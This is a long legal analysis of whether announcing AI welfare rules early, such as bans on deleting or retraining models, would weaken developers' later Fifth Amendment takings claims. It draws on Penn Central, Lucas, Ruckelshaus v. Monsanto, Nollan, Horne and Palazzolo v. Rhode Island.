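# Does early notice of AI welfare rules weaken later takings claims?

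## The takings test and the question about AI welfare rules

The Takings Clause closes the Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." In the simplest case, a government takes title to land for a road and pays the owner. Early courts awarded nothing to owners who kept their property but lost value because of a new law. That changed in 1922 with *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon*. FindLaw's *Regulatory Takings* recounts that Pennsylvania had banned coal mining that might make houses sink, although the homeowners had bought only the surface and had agreed to hold the coal companies harmless. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking." Lawyers call it a regulatory taking when a rule burdens property so heavily that the government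 owes compensation, although it has seized nothing.

Laws that protect AI systems could run into the same doctrine. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that AI systems have, or may come to have, interests that matter morally. A legislature that agreed might pass an AI welfare rule, meaning a legal duty to treat an AI system in certain ways for the system's own sake. A rule against deleting a model or using it for certain work could cost its owner a lot of money. If the owner sued, the court would probably consider whether the owner could have foreseen the rule. A legislature that expects to need such rules later therefore has a reason to consider announcing them now, but it also has reason to worry that the announcement itself will prompt a lawsuit.

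### Two routes to compensation

Owners whose land has lost all economic use have a shorter route to proving a taking. A 1988 South Carolina law stopped David Lucas from building on his two beachfront lots, and the trial court found that the lots had become worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a regulation denying all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, however good its purpose. The exception is for uses barred by a background principle, a limit that was already part of the owner's title. The Court gave the example of a nuclear plant that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault. The state may order its removal without paying, because nuisance law never permitted that use. To rely on this exception, the state must show that existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use. A legislature's declaration that the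 use is harmful is not enough.

*Lucas* gives much less protection to personal property, the legal term for everything other than land and buildings. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that because states have always controlled commerce closely, the owner of such property should know that "new regulation might even render his property economically worthless." He said this holds at least where the property's only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. AI models are personal property, but their owners mostly sell access to them and keep the models themselves, so it isn't obvious whether they meet this condition.

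Recent case law suggests that courts may read the passage broadly. In October 2025 the Tenth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, ruled against hemp distributors whose products Wyoming had outlawed. Judge Harris Hartz wrote that a state "need not provide just compensation every time it adjusts its regulatory scheme," according to Bloomberg Government's *Hemp Businesses Fail to Revive Suit Targeting Wyoming Crackdown* (2025). According to the property-law blog inversecondemnation, the court came close to excluding commercial personal property from the clause altogether. *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a First Circuit case about a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas, points the other way. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that the two judges who struck the law down disagreed about why. One thought the total-loss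 rule applied because publishing a trade secret destroys it completely, while the other would have kept that rule for land but found a taking under the ordinary test.

That ordinary test comes from a dispute over Grand Central Terminal. New York City made the building a protected landmark in 1967 and then refused to let its owner, the Penn Central railroad company, put a 53-story office tower on top. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Trans. Co. v. New York City* (1978), Justice William Brennan admitted that the Court had no "set formula" for such cases. He named three factors for courts to weigh:

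- The economic impact of the rule on the owner.
- The rule's interference with "distinct investment-backed expectations", meaning what an owner who put money into property could reasonably expect to be allowed to do with it.
- The character of the government's action. A physical invasion looks more like a taking than does a program that adjusts benefits and burdens across the economy.

The railroad lost. It could still run the terminal as it had for 65 years, which Brennan took to be its "primary expectation", and earn a reasonable return. He also measured the loss against "the parcel as a whole" rather than the space above the roof alone. The same issue could arise for an AI developer. A ban on deleting one retired model may be a total loss of control over that model but have a negligible effect on the developer's whole business, and nobody yet knows whether a court would measure the loss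 against the model or the business.

Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that the city had picked out about 400 buildings from more than a million and ordered their owners to keep them in good repair for everyone else's benefit. AI welfare rules could easily single out a few companies in the same way, imposing positive duties on them but not on others. Advance notice would do little to answer that objection.

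Courts apply a separate rule to physical appropriation, under which they do no weighing. *An empirical study of implicit takings* (Krier and Sterk, 2016) describes how the Supreme Court applied this rule to personal property in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, where raisin growers had to hand over part of their crop. Most AI welfare rules would leave the system in its owner's possession. A statute that moved the servers into the custody of a public guardian might not, and the owner's expectations would then not matter.

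### Where notice enters

Notice is any information from which a reasonable investor would learn, before investing, that a restriction exists or may come. It belongs under the investment-backed expectations factor of the Penn Central test. A company that builds a product after learning that the law may soon restrict it can hardly claim that the restriction upset its plans. In most later decisions, courts write "reasonable" where Justice Brennan wrote "distinct", so a company gains little by proving that it sincerely expected not to be regulated.

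The factor favored the government in one case that FindLaw describes and the company in another. In *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp.*, the Supreme Court let Congress impose new liability on employers that withdrew from pension plans, partly because those employers had reason to know that Congress might strengthen the pension law. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, the Court refused to make a company that had left coal mining in 1965 pay for retired miners' health care under a law that was passed decades later and that the company could not have anticipated.

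Notice isn't an automatic defense, however. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to bar a takings claim just because the owner had acquired the land after the restriction was in place. It is also unclear how specific a warning must be. In *TakeTok*, a comment on the law that forced a sale or ban of TikTok, Marien finds little Supreme Court guidance on applying *Penn Central* to intangible assets. He proposes that courts ask whether the government's goal has historical antecedents and whether the particular business should have expected the particular means. An AI welfare rule would have a decent answer to the first question, since animal cruelty laws already limit what owners may do to their animals, for the animals' own sake. The second question is harder because nothing in the history of cruelty law would lead a software company to expect a ban on retraining,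 though an early announcement could give it that warning.

### How often owners win

Governments win most of these cases. Thrasher (2025), in *Daunting Odds*, counted 366 regulatory takings decisions in the federal appeals courts from the mid-1970s to 2023, of which claimants won 24, or 6.6%. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, decided 118 of them and ruled for the claimant in five. The count leaves out the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most large compensation claims against the United States, so it is a better guide to suits over state and local rules than to suits over an act of Congress.

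Other counts also show that owners rarely win. Blevins (2025), in *State courts struggle to apply Penn Central test to regulatory takings*, found that owners won 28 of 235 Penn Central cases in state courts, or 11.9%. He works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners and wants the test changed, but his figure is the highest of the three. For the total-loss rule, Brown and Merriam (2023), in *On the Twenty-Fifth Anniversary of Lucas*, reviewed more than 1,700 state and federal cases and found a success rate of 1.6%.

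The 6.6% figure is a poor guide to an AI developer's odds, because these cases are mostly about land and include only disputes that went to judgment. The pattern within the cases may be more useful. Krier and Sterk found that owners almost never won because of a fall in value alone. Successful owners had nearly always suffered interference with something they were already doing. After adjusting for reversals on appeal, Krier and Sterk found that owners did best against bans on existing uses and against orders to spend money to continue a use that had not required that expense before. An AI welfare rule would closely resemble these if it shut down a running service or made the owner pay for welfare reviews to keep it open, but not if it applied only to future models.

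Blevins's survey also found that courts considered fewer than all three factors in over half of the appellate decisions. They relied most on economic impact, almost always to reject the claim. When they did consider expectations, they tended to hold that an owner should always expect more regulation. If courts already assume that owners expect new rules, a formal warning may weaken later claims less than it seems to.

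### What an owner could claim to have lost

The Takings Clause covers "all species of property, real and personal, tangible and intangible", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*. An AI developer's most valuable property is probably its model weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Musser argues that trade secret law is often the only protection for weights. A mathematical process generates them, so they lack the human author that copyright requires, and patents fit only some AI inventions. Training methods and datasets can also be trade secrets. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property under the clause since 1984.

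The hardware is clearly property, but a welfare rule would rarely affect it directly, and chips that can no longer run one model can usually run another. Contracts to supply AI services are a weaker basis for a claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel mill's output, which deprived a buyer of a profitable contract. The buyer received no compensation because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it over.

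How much an owner loses depends on the kind of rule:

- A limit on use might forbid some kinds of work or require that a model be able to end abusive conversations. The owner loses some revenue and keeps the rest of the business, which looks like an ordinary Penn Central claim and a fairly weak one.
- A limit on deletion would make the owner preserve the weights of a retired model. Storage costs money, and a file that must exist is a file that someone may steal, but the secret stays secret. The loss becomes serious if the rule also requires the owner to keep the model running.
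- A limit on retraining could do the most damage. A developer that may not change a model's dispositions without permission may be unable to fix its faults or adapt it to new customers, and a model that stands still loses value quickly while competitors improve.

A rule that made developers publish evidence about a model's welfare could destroy a trade secret if the evidence revealed how they trained the model.

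### Four kinds of notice

"Announcing" a rule can mean several things, and a court has reason to treat them differently.

1. **An enacted rule.** The duty is already in force. Anyone who invests afterwards knows what the law forbids, and can work out what compliance will cost.
2. **An enacted conditional rule.** The legislature has passed the statute, but its duties begin only after a stated finding, the trigger. An example would be a ban on deleting model weights that starts when a scientific panel finds that models of that type are probably sentient. The investor knows what the duty would be, though not whether or when it will apply.
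3. **A pending bill or official announcement.** A sponsor or an agency has said what it wants to do. This may be quite detailed, but it binds no one, and most bills die.
4. **General public awareness.** Researchers and journalists discuss the problem, perhaps along with the developers themselves. An investor learns that regulation is possible and very little about its content.

The order roughly follows legal force, though an investor can learn more from a detailed bill than from a vague statute. Timing also matters, because notice can shape only the expectations of people who have yet to invest. A family may hold a beach lot for fifty years, but AI developers replace their leading models every year or so. A statute passed now would therefore soon predate most of the models on the market, though not the data and know-how that carry over from one model to the next.

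### The disagreement

People who favor early notice can argue that it costs little and affects the one factor a legislature can influence in advance. Investors who build after the warning can price in the risk. If the rule later takes effect, they have lost something they knew they might lose, which gives a court a respectable reason to refuse compensation. Notice can be valuable even though few takings claims succeed, because the sums may be very large. If notice cuts an owner's chance of winning a $1 billion claim from 7% to 2%, it reduces the expected payout by $50 million. A legislature less worried about paying compensation may also be more willing to act. Graduated welfare frameworks, whose duties grow with the evidence of sentience, are one way to give such notice.

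The opposing view is that a statute gives opponents something to sue over, even before it takes effect. The AI company xAI challenged a California disclosure law in December 2025, days before its effective date. The legislature would then have to defend its welfare rule when the evidence for AI sentience is weakest, and an early defeat could set a precedent that hampers later rules. Early notice would help the government on only one of the three factors in the takings test, in a kind of case that governments usually win anyway. Announcing a ban on deletion also gives owners a reason to delete their systems before the ban begins.

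A conditional rule complicates this second argument. Courts require a dispute to be ripe, meaning definite enough to decide, and a developer may struggle to show what it has lost to a duty that might never begin. But the same uncertainty may weaken the notice, since an investor could reasonably have expected that the finding would never be made. The strength of a later takings claim therefore depends largely on how much weight courts have given notice when the owner and the property stayed the same and only the warning changed. The Supreme Court faced almost exactly that situation in 1984, when the pesticide maker Monsanto sued over data it had submitted under successive versions of one statute.

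## Monsanto's pesticide data: one owner under three legal regimes

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must first register it under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), which requires giving the government its test data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has administered FIFRA since 1970. Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million producing the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. Competitors could register similar products more cheaply if the EPA relied on Monsanto's tests. In 1972 and again in 1978, Congress changed what the EPA could do with such data. Monsanto sued over the 1978 version, which it called a taking of its trade secrets.

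In the Supreme Court case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Justice Harry Blackmun grouped the data by when Monsanto had submitted them. The groups differed only in the law in force at the time of submission. Blackmun relied almost entirely on one *Penn Central* factor, the company's investment-backed expectations, and found its force "so overwhelming" for some of the data that it decided the takings question.

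| Date of submission | What the law provided at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | FIFRA was silent on whether the government could publish safety data or use them for a competitor | No taking |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | A company could mark data as trade secrets, and the EPA could then neither publish them nor use them for a competitor without consent | Possible taking |
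| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA could use the data for competitors, in some cases after a ten-year wait, and could publish most safety data | No taking |

### The reasons for each result

From October 1978 onwards, the amended statute specified how long Monsanto would have exclusive use of its data, when competitors would have to offer payment, and what the public could see. The Court readily concluded that a company submitting data on those terms could not reasonably expect better ones.

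Some of the 1978 terms were conditional. The EPA could publish details of a manufacturing process only if its Administrator first determined that disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Blackmun held that Monsanto could expect no secrecy "beyond the limits prescribed in the amended statute itself", and those limits seem to include ones that depend on a later finding. He didn't discuss the manufacturing-process clause separately, though, so the case gives only modest support to a conditional AI welfare rule.

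For the years from 1972 to 1978, Monsanto had what Blackmun called an "explicit governmental guarantee". That was enough for a reasonable expectation, but Monsanto still had to prove that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law, that it had marked them as such when it submitted them, that the EPA's use conflicted with the guarantee, and that any payment it won from a competitor in arbitration fell short of its loss. No arbitration had taken place yet, so the Court found only that a taking was possible. It also threw out the lower court's order forbidding the EPA to use the data. Congress could still change the rules despite the guarantee, but the government might have to compensate Monsanto for the change.

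The justices disagreed about the oldest data, submitted before 1972. At that time the only protection came from the Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal law that bars federal employees from disclosing business secrets without legal authority. Blackmun thought the Act did not promise confidentiality, because Congress could authorize disclosure later. Pesticide makers had long faced public concern and heavy regulation, so he saw a substantial possibility that the government would decide to publish their data.

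Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point. The trial court had found that until 1970 the government's policy was to keep such data confidential, and the Trade Secrets Act imposed criminal penalties for disclosure. She also noted that the industry was at least as heavily regulated after 1972 as before. If regulation alone made it unreasonable to expect secrecy, the companies that submitted data in 1975 should have lost too. The majority never answered her directly, and its position makes sense only if an express promise outweighs what a regulated company should otherwise expect.

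### Warnings, promises and their dates

Two rules follow from the case. A company that knows the terms before it submits its property to them can't later claim that they upset its expectations. But an explicit government promise creates a protected expectation, even in an industry where the government's silence would not have created one.

Both rules depend on what the company knew on the day it submitted the data. In 1975 Congress extended the 1972 protections back to data submitted since January 1, 1970. The Supreme Court gave this extension no weight, because a company that submitted data in 1971 had not relied on protections that did not yet exist. By the same reasoning, the 1978 amendments did not erase the expectations Monsanto had formed in, say, 1976.

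The relevant date for an AI model is less clear. The trial court in *Monsanto* found that developing a pesticide takes 14 to 22 years, so much of the data that Monsanto submitted in late 1978 probably came from research it had paid for while the old guarantee was in force. But the Court looked at when the company chose to submit the data, which was after the terms changed, rather than when it spent the money. AI developers make no such submission unless a law requires one. A government would want a court to use the date when the developer released the model or applied for permission to run it. The developer would want the date of the training run, when it spent much of the money. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, takes the developer's approach when he asks what xAI expected when it developed the information that California now wants disclosed.

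The case is also weaker evidence for the value of early notice than it first appears. Monsanto lost on the data from before 1972, when the statute was silent, and on the data from after 1978, when the statute was detailed, so the government did as well without a warning as with one. The 1978 amendments mattered to later claims mainly because they ended a promise that Congress had made in 1972. In an industry with a long history of regulation, a formal warning may therefore add little unless there is an earlier promise to withdraw.

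AI developers don't have that history with welfare rules, so a warning could change more. But Hattingh argues that because AI regulation was in its infancy when xAI built its datasets, the company could not reasonably have assumed that no rules would follow. A court that accepted this would treat an industry's newness as a reason to expect regulation, much as Blackmun treated an industry's age, and early notice would again add little. However, Hattingh is writing about disclosure rules, which many consumer industries already face, and developers would have less reason to expect a duty owed to the product itself.

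Lower courts still use Blackmun's argument from history. Oregon requires drug makers to report pricing information to a state regulator, which keeps trade secrets confidential unless the public interest requires disclosure. According to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025), a law firm bulletin, the Ninth Circuit held that this exception does not always upset reasonable expectations, relying on the industry's long history of regulation. In February 2026, PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in highly regulated industries categorically lack such expectations in their trade secrets.

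The rule about promises matters more for legislatures that want to reassure AI companies. If a state promised developers never to impose welfare duties on them and then did so, it would have given them the kind of expectation that Monsanto had from 1972 to 1978. Exclusion statutes, which declare that AI systems cannot be legal persons, could raise this problem if a court read them as promises to owners. But the 1972 guarantee was specific. It covered marked data and barred a named agency from specified actions. The ordinary law that leaves companies free to delete their own files looks more like the Trade Secrets Act, which the majority found too general to count as a guarantee. Repealing a promise also helps the state only from the date of repeal, so a legislature that regrets one has a reason to repeal it early.

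### The voluntary exchange and its limits

Monsanto also argued that the government could not require a company to give up its property in order to register a pesticide. Blackmun replied that submitting data in return for the economic advantages of registration "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the company knew the conditions and they were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. He pointed out that Monsanto had continued to expand its research and submit data after 1978. He added that if the company valued secrecy more than American sales, it could skip registration and sell the pesticide only abroad.

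The Supreme Court has twice refused to extend this argument to ordinary activities such as building a house or selling a product. If the argument applied there, a government could announce that anyone who wants to do these things must first give something up, and then treat everyone who goes ahead as having agreed.

The Supreme Court first refused to extend *Monsanto*'s reasoning about notice in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace their beachfront bungalow with a larger house. The Commission would grant a permit only if they let the public walk across their stretch of beach. It had attached similar conditions to 43 of 60 nearby permits and had announced the policy publicly. Justice Brennan, in dissent, cited *Monsanto* and argued that the announcement left the couple with no reasonable expectation of keeping the public out.

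Justice Scalia answered him in a footnote, calling it a "peculiar proposition" that the government could alter property rights just by claiming something for itself. Monsanto had received a valuable government benefit, but the right to build on one's own land "cannot remotely be described as a 'governmental benefit'", even though the owner may need a permit. An announcement therefore could not turn the Commission's demand into a voluntary exchange. It also did not matter that the Nollans had bought the lot after the policy began. The Commission could not have taken the easement from the earlier owners without compensation, so those owners had passed on their full rights with the land.

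The footnote weighs heavily against the idea that a legislature can weaken claims by announcing its intentions, but Scalia started from the premise that taking the easement outright would have required compensation. If a welfare rule leaves the model with its owner, whether it is a taking at all depends partly on the owner's expectations, so an announcement could still weaken a claim.

The second refusal came in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a Supreme Court case about raisins. A federal program required growers to hand over 47% of their raisin crop in one season and 30% in the next. The government argued that they had chosen to enter the raisin market and could have sold their grapes for juice or wine instead. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected that argument, holding that selling produce across state lines is not a special benefit that the government may withhold until the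 seller gives up constitutional rights. He distinguished *Monsanto* because raisins are not dangerous, whereas the company in that case had received a license to sell dangerous chemicals, and the condition concerned information about those dangers.

Eight of the nine justices joined that part of the opinion. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reads the joke as a serious suggestion that the government may destroy some property rights when a product seriously endangers health, but not in other contexts.

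### A license to operate an AI model

Suppose a legislature requires a license to operate a large AI model and requires each licensee to preserve the model's weights. The government would cite *Monsanto*, because the developer knew the terms and applied anyway. Musser sees the case as a rough guide for licensing rules that require disclosure. If a developer must submit information to get a license, the government can protect itself by not promising to keep it secret. He reports that some scholars think the lack of such a promise defeats any takings claim, while others think that making a company surrender property for a license is itself an unconstitutional condition.

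The developer would cite *Horne* and argue that selling access to AI models is an ordinary business, like selling raisins. Companies do it without a license, and a legislature should not be able to turn it into a government benefit just by requiring permission. This argument is strong, but on its own it would also apply to pesticides, since Congress created the registration requirement for them too. *Horne* seems to depend on how dangerous the product is and whether the condition relates to that danger.

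The most capable models are arguably closer to pesticides than to raisins in how dangerous they are. Hattingh notes that two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would make frontier developers disclose how they guard against catastrophic risks. The weaker part of the government's case is the link between the danger and the condition it imposes. Monsanto had to supply safety data about a product that might poison people, but a duty to preserve a model's weights protects the model and does nothing to protect the public from it.

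*Nollan* raises the same difficulty because it allows a permit condition only if the condition serves the same purpose as refusing the permit would. Kelman (2019), in *Is Nollan Just an Exactions Case?*, explains that without this link the owner has not truly granted the property, and the state has taken it. A ban on deletion would therefore fit poorly in a license meant to prevent cyberattacks. It would fit better in one meant to prevent the mistreatment of possibly sentient systems, provided the state could forbid operating the model on that ground. Animal cruelty law is the obvious precedent for such a purpose, but it offers limited certainty. A law-review article named after the raisin case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, observes that the Court left the decision's implications for cruelty statutes to later cases.

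A duty to admit inspectors is probably an easier condition to defend. In *Cedar Point* (2021), the Supreme Court treated government-authorized entry onto private land as a taking but made an exception for access required as a condition of a permit, license or registration. The majority expected most health and safety inspections to survive for this reason, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's Environmental, Natural Resources, & Energy Law Blog. A court would still have to decide whether an inspection for the model's benefit belongs with those inspections.

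Timing matters here as well, because an exchange is voluntary only if the company can refuse it. Hattingh makes this point about California's training-data law. The state can call disclosure a condition of doing business there, but that description fits poorly for services that developers have offered since 2022, because those companies can no longer opt out. A welfare license would have the same problem. A developer could decline the terms before training a model, but afterward it would have to accept them or write off much of what it spent.

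A ban on deletion is even harder to present as an exchange if it covers every existing model. Monsanto could keep its data secret by giving up American sales, but a developer that closed its service would still have to store the weights. The legislature could avoid this problem by applying the duty only to models released under the new license. Every developer covered would then have applied for a license knowing the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. However, models already in use would remain unprotected.

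## Palazzolo v. Rhode Island: buying land after the rule was passed

Monsanto owned its data throughout, so the Supreme Court only had to consider what the company knew when it submitted each batch. Land, however, may be sold years after a rule has restricted its use. The leading decision on whether the buyer can still bring a takings claim is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001). The Court held that knowing about the rule does not automatically bar the buyer's claim. If it did, a government could impose a harsh restriction, wait for the land to change hands and never pay. But five of the nine justices wrote or joined opinions under which buying after the rule was passed can still count against the owner.

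### The marsh at Winnapaug Pond

In 1959 Anthony Palazzolo and some associates formed a company, Shore Gardens, to buy three undeveloped parcels between a beach road and a tidal pond in Westerly, Rhode Island. He later bought the associates out. After selling a few lots, the company had 74 left on about 20 acres. About 18 of those acres were salt marsh, which needed up to six feet of fill before anyone could build on it. Shore Gardens applied three times in the 1960s for permission to fill the marsh. A state agency approved two of the requests, then withdrew its approval because of the environmental damage.

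Rhode Island created a Coastal Resources Management Council in 1971. Under the Council's rules, an owner could fill a coastal wetland only with a special exception, which required a "compelling public purpose". In 1978 the state revoked Shore Gardens' charter for unpaid taxes, and the land passed automatically to Palazzolo, the company's sole shareholder. The Council refused his 1983 request to fill the whole marsh. In 1985 he asked to fill 11 acres for a private beach club, and the Council refused again, finding no compelling public purpose.

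Palazzolo sued for $3,150,000, an appraiser's estimate of what a 74-house subdivision would have been worth. The state replied that he could still build a house on a dry part of the property, which made that part worth about $200,000.

The Rhode Island Supreme Court ruled against Palazzolo in 2000. It held that his claim was not ripe and that he had not suffered a total loss under *Lucas*, because the land still had $200,000 in value. It also reasoned that the wetland rules were already in force when he became the owner in 1978, so he never acquired a right to fill the marsh and could not reasonably have expected to fill it. This amounted to a rule that anyone who acquires restricted property is presumed to know about the restriction and can't claim that it is a taking.

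The argument for such a rule is that states create property rights, so a state can pass a law that shapes the rights people acquire later. On this view, a later buyer gets whatever the seller still had to sell and presumably pays less for it, so the buyer has lost nothing.

### Why the majority rejected an automatic bar

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, replied that the state could not put "so potent a Hobbesian stick into the Lockean bundle." Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of sticks, each a separate right. Thomas Hobbes thought property depends on the sovereign, while John Locke thought people have a right to it before any government exists.

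Kennedy thought that a change of owner does not make an unreasonable law reasonable. His main objection was that if a transfer of land ended the right to compensation, the state could put "an expiration date on the Takings Clause". All land changes hands eventually, so the state would only have to defend a law against the people who owned land when it passed, and even an extreme restriction would become safe from challenge with time.

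He also thought the bar was unfair to the original owner. An owner usually can't bring a regulatory takings claim until an agency has decided what the rule allows on that particular property, which can take years. Under the bar, an owner who died in the meantime could not leave the claim to an heir. An owner who sold would get a lower price because the buyer could not sue, and the state would benefit by avoiding the claim.

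The bar would also make owners' rights depend on their age and wealth. An elderly owner might die before the claim was ready, and one who needed money would have to sell and lose the claim, while younger or richer owners could hold the land until then.

When a government condemns land outright, the payment goes to whoever owned it at the time, not to a later buyer. Kennedy distinguished those cases from Palazzolo's because in a condemnation everyone knows at once what the government has taken. He also relied on the *Nollan* footnote, in which the Court had treated the earlier owners as passing on their full rights with the land.

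Rhode Island also relied on the exception in *Lucas* for background principles, arguing that once a legislature passes a restriction, it becomes part of the title that every later owner receives. Kennedy answered that background principles come from a state's shared legal traditions and must apply to all owners alike. A ban on filling marshes can't limit the title of someone who bought in 1979 but not that of a neighbor who bought in 1969. Courts should look at objective matters, such as what kind of use the law forbids. He declined to say when a statute could become a background principle, but held that enactment alone does not make it one. Passing a conditional AI welfare rule would therefore not by itself make the rule part of the title to every model trained afterward.

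Kennedy acknowledged that an ordinary law, such as a new zoning ordinance, can reduce the value of land without taking it, because the law "can be understood as reasonable by all concerned".

### Five votes for counting the timing

Justice O'Connor (2001) supplied the majority's fifth vote in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* but wrote separately to explain how she understood the ruling. She thought the state court was wrong to treat the date of the rule as decisive, but that it would be "just as much error to expunge this consideration", because the rules in place when someone acquires property help determine which expectations are reasonable. She also mentioned other evidence, such as how much development the authorities had permitted.

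That last remark worried some environmental lawyers. Echeverria (2001), in *A Preliminary Assessment of Palazzolo v. Rhode Island*, took it to mean that regulators who rarely use their power may lose it, since owners will come to expect permission. A conditional AI welfare rule might have this problem if nobody convened the scientific panel for ten years after the legislature passed it. Developers could then argue that they had good reason to ignore the rule.

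Justice Scalia, who also joined the majority, thought that whether a restriction existed when the buyer bought the land "should have no bearing" on whether it is a taking, unless the restriction is a background principle of state property or nuisance law. In his view, a buyer does not have to assume that a law is valid if it is unconstitutional without compensation.

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented on different grounds. He thought that a taking, like any other transfer of property, happens on a particular date, and that only the owner on that date can claim compensation. If the wetland rules took any property, they took it from Shore Gardens, so Palazzolo had no claim to compensation for it. Stevens compared him to someone who buys an orchard and then demands payment for fruit that a trespasser stole before the sale. But he added in a footnote that an owner may buy with notice of a rule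 and suffer the taking later, when officials apply it, and that the notice would then be relevant, though not necessarily decisive.

Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg, David Souter and Stephen Breyer thought the claim was not ripe. In a dissent that the other two joined, Ginsburg agreed that a transfer of title can weaken a claim. Breyer wrote separately that a transfer should not always bar a claim, but that expectations ordinarily lose force "rapidly and dramatically" as property keeps changing hands.

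| Justices | What follows if the owner acquired the property after the rule |
|---|---|
| O'Connor | The timing is one factor among several |
| Stevens | No compensation if the rule itself was the taking; a factor if the taking came after the purchase |
| Ginsburg and Souter | The transfer can weaken the claim |
| Breyer | The transfer can weaken the claim but does not always bar it |
| Scalia | The timing is irrelevant |
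| Kennedy, Rehnquist and Thomas | No automatic bar, and no separate view on whether timing otherwise counts |

Five justices thought timing could matter, and one thought it never could. Four of the five dissented from the judgment, so their views did not make a holding. Echeverria still thought that O'Connor's opinion gave the best reading of the case, and lower courts had good reason to follow it, since a claimant who needed timing to be irrelevant could rely on only one vote.

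Stevens's footnote is probably the most useful passage for a conditional rule, which is passed on one date and starts to apply on another. Suppose a legislature passes a ban on deleting models in 2027, a developer trains a model in 2029, and a scientific panel makes the finding that triggers the ban in 2031. The developer had notice when it trained the model, but it also owned the model when the duty began. Even Stevens, who took the narrowest view of who may sue, would probably have let that developer claim compensation and then counted the notice against the claim. He also warned that if officials interpret an old rule in a way nobody could have foreseen, their decision may amount to a new law. The bump-stock ban later raised a similar problem, and a vague trigger could raise it for AI.

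### Can a state define expectations away?

The Penn Central test protects reasonable expectations, but people form many of their expectations by looking at the law. A legislature could therefore announce that it may restrict anything at any time, then argue that no owner could reasonably have expected otherwise. If that argument worked, the Takings Clause would protect owners only from restrictions imposed without warning. This is usually called the circularity objection.

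O'Connor wrote that the state would have "far too much power to redefine property rights upon passage of title" if existing rules always determined what an owner could expect and those expectations always decided the case. But she also thought ignoring existing rules would give some buyers a windfall.

Suppose a lot is worth $1 million without a restriction and $200,000 with it. The owner sells it for $200,000. If the buyer then sues and wins $800,000, the buyer receives compensation for the seller's loss.

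Scalia didn't see why this should help the government. He noted that clever buyers profit from other people's ignorance at auctions and on stock exchanges. If fairness did require someone to give up the $800,000, he argued, it should go to the original owner. Letting the state keep it was like making someone who bought stolen goods cheaply hand the profit to the thief. O'Connor replied that Scalia had confused whether a state has the authority to pass a law with whether it owes compensation for it. A state can have that authority and still owe compensation, and expectations matter only to the second question. Scalia answered that taking property without paying is wrong even when the purpose is lawful.

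The windfall may also be smaller than O'Connor suggested. If buyers know the claim comes with the land and give it a 30% chance of success, they should be willing to pay up to about $440,000 for the lot. The seller would then recover some of the loss through the price. A large windfall requires a seller who does not know the claim exists.

O'Connor's approach reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because a state still gains something by passing a law early that counts against later owners. The main limit on this advantage is Kennedy's suggestion that a prior law shapes expectations when people can understand it as reasonable. A court has to judge that reasonableness by some standard other than the law's own existence. A duty to store the weights of retired models at modest cost might meet that standard, but a ban on ever retraining a model might not, however early the legislature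 announced it. Early notice could therefore help the state least with the rules that would be most expensive to compensate.

### How Palazzolo lost

The Supreme Court agreed that Palazzolo had not suffered a total loss and sent the case back for the Penn Central analysis, which the state courts had not properly done. In an order in *Anthony Palazzolo v. State of Rhode Island*, the Rhode Island Supreme Court asked for information about the original purchase price, the six lots that Shore Gardens had sold and how much of the land lay below high tide.

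Judge Edwin Gale heard eleven more days of evidence in 2004 and ruled for the state the following July in *Anthony Palazzolo v. State of Rhode Island* (2005). He found that the subdivision would have been a public nuisance, because nitrogen from its septic systems would almost certainly have ruined the pond. He also found that half the property lay below the high-water mark, where state law had long reserved the land for the public. Both findings rested on background principles that did not depend on the 1971 statute.

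Gale also went through the Penn Central factors. On economic impact, he concluded that the wetland rules had not cost Palazzolo anything. He accepted the state's estimate that a 50-house subdivision would be worth $158,000 after site preparation costs. If Palazzolo could build only above the high-water mark, a 17-house version would be worth $8,000. The single lot he was allowed to develop was worth between $154,000 and $200,000 and needed little work.

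On expectations, Gale began with 1959, when Palazzolo first invested, and not with 1978. He listed several reasons why Palazzolo should not have expected much:

- He had invested a modest sum, and Shore Gardens had sold the six best lots almost immediately. He testified that he was left with "the worst of them".
- His original partner, a lawyer with experience in real estate, had quickly sold out to him.
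- Rhode Island had regulated the filling of tidal land since 1876, and the state's application forms had reminded him of this in 1962.
- There was a "well publicized and growing nationwide movement" to preserve ecologically valuable land.

Gale cited O'Connor for the view that timing "can and should be considered", but he did so in a footnote. The claim would have failed even without the 1971 law, so the law made little difference.

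The preservation movement is a more surprising item because it is such vague notice. If one court can count growing public concern for wetlands, another could count growing concern for AI welfare, but this decision is weak support for doing so. The movement was one consideration among many in a single trial court's decision, and Gale had already rejected the claim on other grounds. He also dated the movement to the second half of the twentieth century, so much of it presumably came after Palazzolo bought his interest in 1959.

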